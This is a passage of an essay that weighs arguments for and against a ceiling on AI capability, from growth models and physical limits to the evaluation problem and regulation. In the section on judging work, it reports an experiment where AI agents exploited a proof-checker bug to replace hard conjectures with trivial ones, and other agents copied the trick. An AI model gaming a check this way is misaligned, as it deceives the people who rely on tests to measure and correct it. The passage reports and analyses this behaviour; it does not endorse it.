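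Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. One example is a system that improves at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, where *A* is its capability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and proposes testing for it by measuring power, bandwidth and benchmark scores.

Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which world population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. He uses the case to show that accelerating growth often slows down. But population still rose from about 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion, so the forecast's failure didn't mean that growth had stopped in 1960.

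### Problems that are too hard for any computer

Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem applies to every route that uses ordinary computation. Complexity theory also identifies problems that a computer could solve in principle, but not in a practical amount of time. Genewein and colleagues give the example of perfect chess. Proving that a move is the best possible can require a search too large for any computer, so even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. But chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without playing perfectly.

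To limit AI in practice, a theorem would have to show that a useful problem has no good approximate solution either. The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October 2026, implies limits of this kind for many optimisation problems. These limits also apply to human planners, though, and they concern the worst cases, so typical cases may be much easier. Genewein and colleagues add that, for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding one and running it.

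Designing better AI might have steeply diminishing returns. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes this as very plausible and compares machine design to chess. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after a time *T* is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which grows barely faster than a straight line. This would rule out an explosion but still allow large gains. The formula gives a twentyfold increase between *T* = 10 and *T* = 100, and it has no upper limit.

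### What physics allows

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. At that limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, but 10^15 operations a second is a common middle figure. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the Landauer limit would allow about 7,000 times as much computation as the brain does on the same power.

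Today's chip technology will reach its own limit much sooner. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. That would constrain any route that relied on such chips, but the limit doesn't apply to all physical computers.

Other physical limits rule out infinite capability in a finite machine, but they are even further above the performance of a brain. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold. No signal can travel faster than light, but nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, roughly a million times slower than signals in electronic circuits.

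It would also be a strange coincidence if physical limits capped intelligence at human level. The body's energy supply and the width of the birth canal limit the size of the human brain, but neither limits a data centre. This doesn't show how much more intelligence extra computation would produce, but Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near human level, at least if many systems work together.

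The most serious physical constraint may be the time that real-world processes take. A computer can speed up a calculation, but not a chemical reaction or a ten-year study of a drug, unless it can simulate them accurately. Genewein and colleagues point out that this could tie progress to the pace of experiments if AI has to discover new concepts by testing them against reality. That would slow every route at that stage, but it would not put a ceiling on capability, because AI could still run many experiments at once and choose them better than people do.

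### What the human brain proves

Even Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that criticises fears of an intelligence explosion, begins its account of Bostrom's case with the premise that thinking minds exist. A human brain has general intelligence, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses less power than many light bulbs. The laws of nature therefore don't forbid general intelligence, and it doesn't need the output of a power station. Evolution produced the brain without a theory of intelligence, so a complete theory isn't necessary either.

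An opponent of AGI can accept that people are intelligent physical systems and still argue that machines will never match them, because the brain's existence does not prove that a digital computer can do everything neurons do, or that people will ever discover or copy the brain's methods. The best-known arguments of this kind are that ordinary computers cannot match human intelligence, or that nobody could find the right program. The brain's existence also does not prove that anything can be much more intelligent than a person. That claim needs a further argument, such as the one Genewein and colleagues make from large numbers of fast, cooperating systems.

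### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For a set of rules *F*, he constructed a statement that amounts to "*F* cannot prove this statement". If *F* proved it, the statement would be false, so if *F* proves only true statements, it cannot prove this one, and the statement is therefore true.

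The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a person can see that the statement is true. A machine that follows *F* cannot prove it, so the person can do something the machine can't. Since this works for any *F*, Lucas concluded that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books and used it to support his theory of quantum processes in the brain.

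Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument, because people can't see that the statement is true unless they know that *F* is consistent. A machine can also prove that if *F* is consistent, the statement is true. Nobody could be sure that rules complicated enough to describe a whole mind are consistent, and people often contradict themselves. So neither the person nor the machine has shown an ability that the other lacks.

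Chalmers replied that even if Penrose were right, the limit would apply only to ordinary computers, and engineers might build machines that use the same physics as the brain. The mathematical results of 2026 show that computers can do a great deal of research mathematics without whatever Penrose thinks they lack. They do not refute him, because he never said that computers could not prove difficult theorems.

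Gödel's theorem also limits one design for a self-improving machine. Genewein and colleagues discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. It will miss any useful change whose benefit it cannot prove. AI developers avoid this limit by trying changes and measuring the results.

### Complex systems and the limits of modelling

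In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence. They say that intelligence depends on the brain, a complex system whose parts and behaviour keep changing with its history and surroundings. A computer can run only what mathematics can describe, and in their view mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough to reproduce what they do.

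The argument would apply permanently to every route that runs on computers. But a machine does not need an accurate model of the brain to match its abilities, just as an aircraft designer does not need an accurate model of a bird. A weather simulation can produce realistic storms even though it cannot predict a particular storm months ahead. Similarly, an AI could give an intelligent answer without reproducing what a particular person would say. The argument is stronger against brain emulation, because small errors in a copy might grow, but an emulation that gradually came to think differently from the original person could still be intelligent.

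Landgrebe and Smith had also argued, in their 2019 paper *There Is No General AI*, that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges who talked to both a person and GPT-4.5 chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and the model had instructions to play a particular character. The experiment is evidence against the view that human conversation is too complex for a computer to imitate, though it doesn't show that a model could pass for a person over a week.

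### A proof about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect examples of what people did in particular situations. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They prove that if some method could always do this in a practical amount of time, computers could also quickly solve NP-hard problems, a large class for which nearly all computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

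The proof depends on the word "always", which requires a method to work for any pattern in the examples, including patterns built to conceal an extremely hard problem. Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about which patterns can occur. He says that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that each learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

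Van Rooij and colleagues prove something like the claim that no quick method opens every combination lock. AI developers need only something like a method that opens many locks, such as trying birthdays because people often choose them. The proof also uses no particular fact about human beings, so the same reasoning would apply to examples of translated sentences or protein shapes, and machines have learned to predict both. Human behaviour as a whole is much more varied, which is a good reason to expect it to be harder to learn, but the proof does not measure how much harder.

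A sound version of the argument would cover systems that learn to act like people from examples of human behaviour. It would still leave open other routes, such as a brain emulation, which copies the mechanism, or an agent that learned from its own experience and became intelligent in a way unlike any person. AI does not have to match a specified pattern of behaviour to surpass people, just as evolution did not have to match one to produce them.

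The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues more simply that nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build one smarter than people, so the forecast that this will happen by 2030 is "completely baseless". Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would make every forecast of a new technology baseless, because anyone who could describe an invention that exactly would already have it. AlphaZero's designers could not have listed the moves that would beat the best chess programs. Hattiangadi's argument is a good reason to doubt predicted dates, but it gives no reason to expect a ceiling.

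### Discoveries that get harder to make

Thorstad's case against the singularity is more modest than these proofs and harder to answer. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says his objections do not show that a singularity is physically impossible. But he doubts that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

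Thorstad's main reason is that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones are gone. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. He argues that replacing people with AI would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than in the researchers.

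He is right about that, but harder discoveries need not slow progress if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so it doubled about 21 times in that period. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over those 21 doublings, so each doubling required about 15% more researchers than the last. Suppose AI did all the research, and each doubling of chip performance let a company run twice as many artificial researchers. Their number would grow by 100% when only about 15% more were needed, so progress would speed up.

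Ord gives the general condition for a model in which AI does the research and computing hardware stays fixed. Let *λ* measure how much extra researchers help, so that *λ* = 1 if doubling their number doubles the pace. Let *β* measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent in the growth equation is then

*p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth is faster than exponential if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. The figures for Moore's law imply a ratio of about 5. This supports the case for an explosion, but chip research is only one field, and a new generation of chips also needs new factories.

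*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) uses this kind of evidence to answer Thorstad and other critics. A reader who checked one of its sources found that the 90% range for the ratio ran from 0.82 to 2.42 for software that solves a standard kind of optimisation problem. That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress, so the evidence does not settle which to expect, even for a well-studied type of software.

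Readers also disputed whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. One objected that copies of a single engineer would all share her blind spots. The reply was that copies could retrain and work on different things, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker ones. Copies probably help a lot at first and less later, but nobody knows where the gains would run out.

Thorstad's next objection is that one bottleneck can hold back the whole process, just as steps that must happen in sequence limit a team of agents. But even if a bottleneck held research to ten times its present speed, AI would complete a decade of research in a year. He also mentions physical constraints, such as overheating and transistors only about ten atoms wide, which limit a particular kind of chip.

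His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. How fast intelligence has grown therefore depends partly on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence.

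Some defenders of the hypothesis now give up its most extreme version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the fastest scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. These replies accept much of Thorstad's doubt about sustained growth. But even the weak version involves AI that improves rapidly, so his argument does little to help prove a ceiling.

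### How strong the feedback loop is now

The technology writer Ramez Naam puts a number on the doubt. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that AI's present contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the process to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, an improvement of one unit might help produce a further 0.2 units, which helps produce 0.04, and so on. The total is

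1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

With 0.1 in place of 0.2, the total is about 1.11. The loop would add 11 to 25% to the progress that people and money produce, but it would not cause runaway growth.

Economists have found similar reasons for doubt. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, because adding more agents also adds repetition and waste.

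There is evidence on the other side too. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but METR has since estimated that AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Smith warns that METR relied on data that outsiders cannot see. He also reports Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, because persistence and wide knowledge help in both and a computer can often check the result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, though he accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities. The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, since checking a training method can require a large experiment, which is much more work than checking a proof.

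None of these sceptics gives a reason to expect a permanent ceiling. Naam's estimate describes the loop with current AI and could change as AI takes over more of the work. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of other technologies, and he says he could be wrong. Smith, who is undecided about an explosion, wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that AI in 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not one happens.

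### Whether better chips will run out

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a stronger conclusion from the limits of hardware. A computer has to move data between memory and processor, and moving it farther takes more time and energy. Dettmers argues that the transformer is already close to the best design for such hardware. He also says that the chips used for AI stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, and that most gains since then came from steps that engineers cannot repeat for long, such as less precise arithmetic. Since steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation, he expected scaling to run out within a year or two.

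Dan Fu, who also works on making AI run efficiently, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He pointed out that recent training runs had used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that the models of 2025 were trained on older and smaller clusters than the ones companies were then building. Developers could therefore gain a good deal even if chips stopped improving immediately. These gains are finite too, so they would postpone Dettmers's limit but not remove it.

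Better chips are also only one source of progress. At the rates Genewein and colleagues assume, growing investment and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 7.5 each year if chips stopped improving. If investment also stopped growing, better algorithms alone would multiply it nearly 60,000-fold in a decade. Algorithms may not keep improving at that rate, especially if researchers need ever larger experiments to improve them, but Dettmers would need to show that algorithms will stop improving too.

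His definition of AGI includes physical work, so the mathematics of 2026 does not refute his headline claim. But his argument does not cover every route. The brain keeps its memory and processing close together and runs on 20 watts, so the physical limits on moving data do not rule out general intelligence in a different kind of machine. A method as efficient as Byrnes expects could run on chips that people already own.

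### Judging work that people cannot judge

The "evaluation problem", as Genewein and colleagues call it, is the obstacle most likely to appear close to human level. To improve an AI, developers need to know which of two versions is better. People can compare answers they understand, but once both versions are better than any expert, human judgement becomes slow and unreliable. Training may then stall or reward answers that only look better.

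AI agents are also good at finding faults in a test. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which agents exploited a bug in a proof checker, one of the best kinds of test available. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference, and one discovered that the bug let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

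The problem would affect any route that relies on training, including world models, self-play outside games and brain-like AGI. A brain emulation could reach human level without such a test, because it would copy something that already works. Its developers would need a test only to go beyond human level.

Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI create new tests, for example by making systems compete. They also suggest measuring progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, where feedback is more meaningful but rarer. Neither approach solves the evaluation problem yet. However, a lack of quick tests need not stop progress. People can see whether a treatment cures patients or a bridge stands without understanding its design, and evolution produced human intelligence without measuring it. Such feedback is slow, so the evaluation problem could delay superhuman AI for a long time,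 but no one has proved that it is unsolvable.

### Limits that people choose

Governments could also hold AI below the level that technology allows. Ord lists several ways to restrict AI that improves AI, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on particular methods. Genewein and colleagues add that serious accidents could turn the public against further development. Competition between companies and countries works against such restraint, because each may fear that a rival will continue.

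How governments wrote such a limit would determine whether it covered every route. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Those rules could restrict large LLMs and world models but miss a brain-like AGI that learned on one graphics card. A rule based on what a system can do would cover more routes, but inspectors would need good tests of capability, which is the evaluation problem again.

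A successful ban could last for generations without showing that further progress was impossible. The largest nuclear explosion in history was a Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961. The bomb's designers had planned a version twice as powerful. The record has stood for 65 years because governments saw little use for bigger bombs and later agreed to restrict testing, not because physics rules out a larger explosion.
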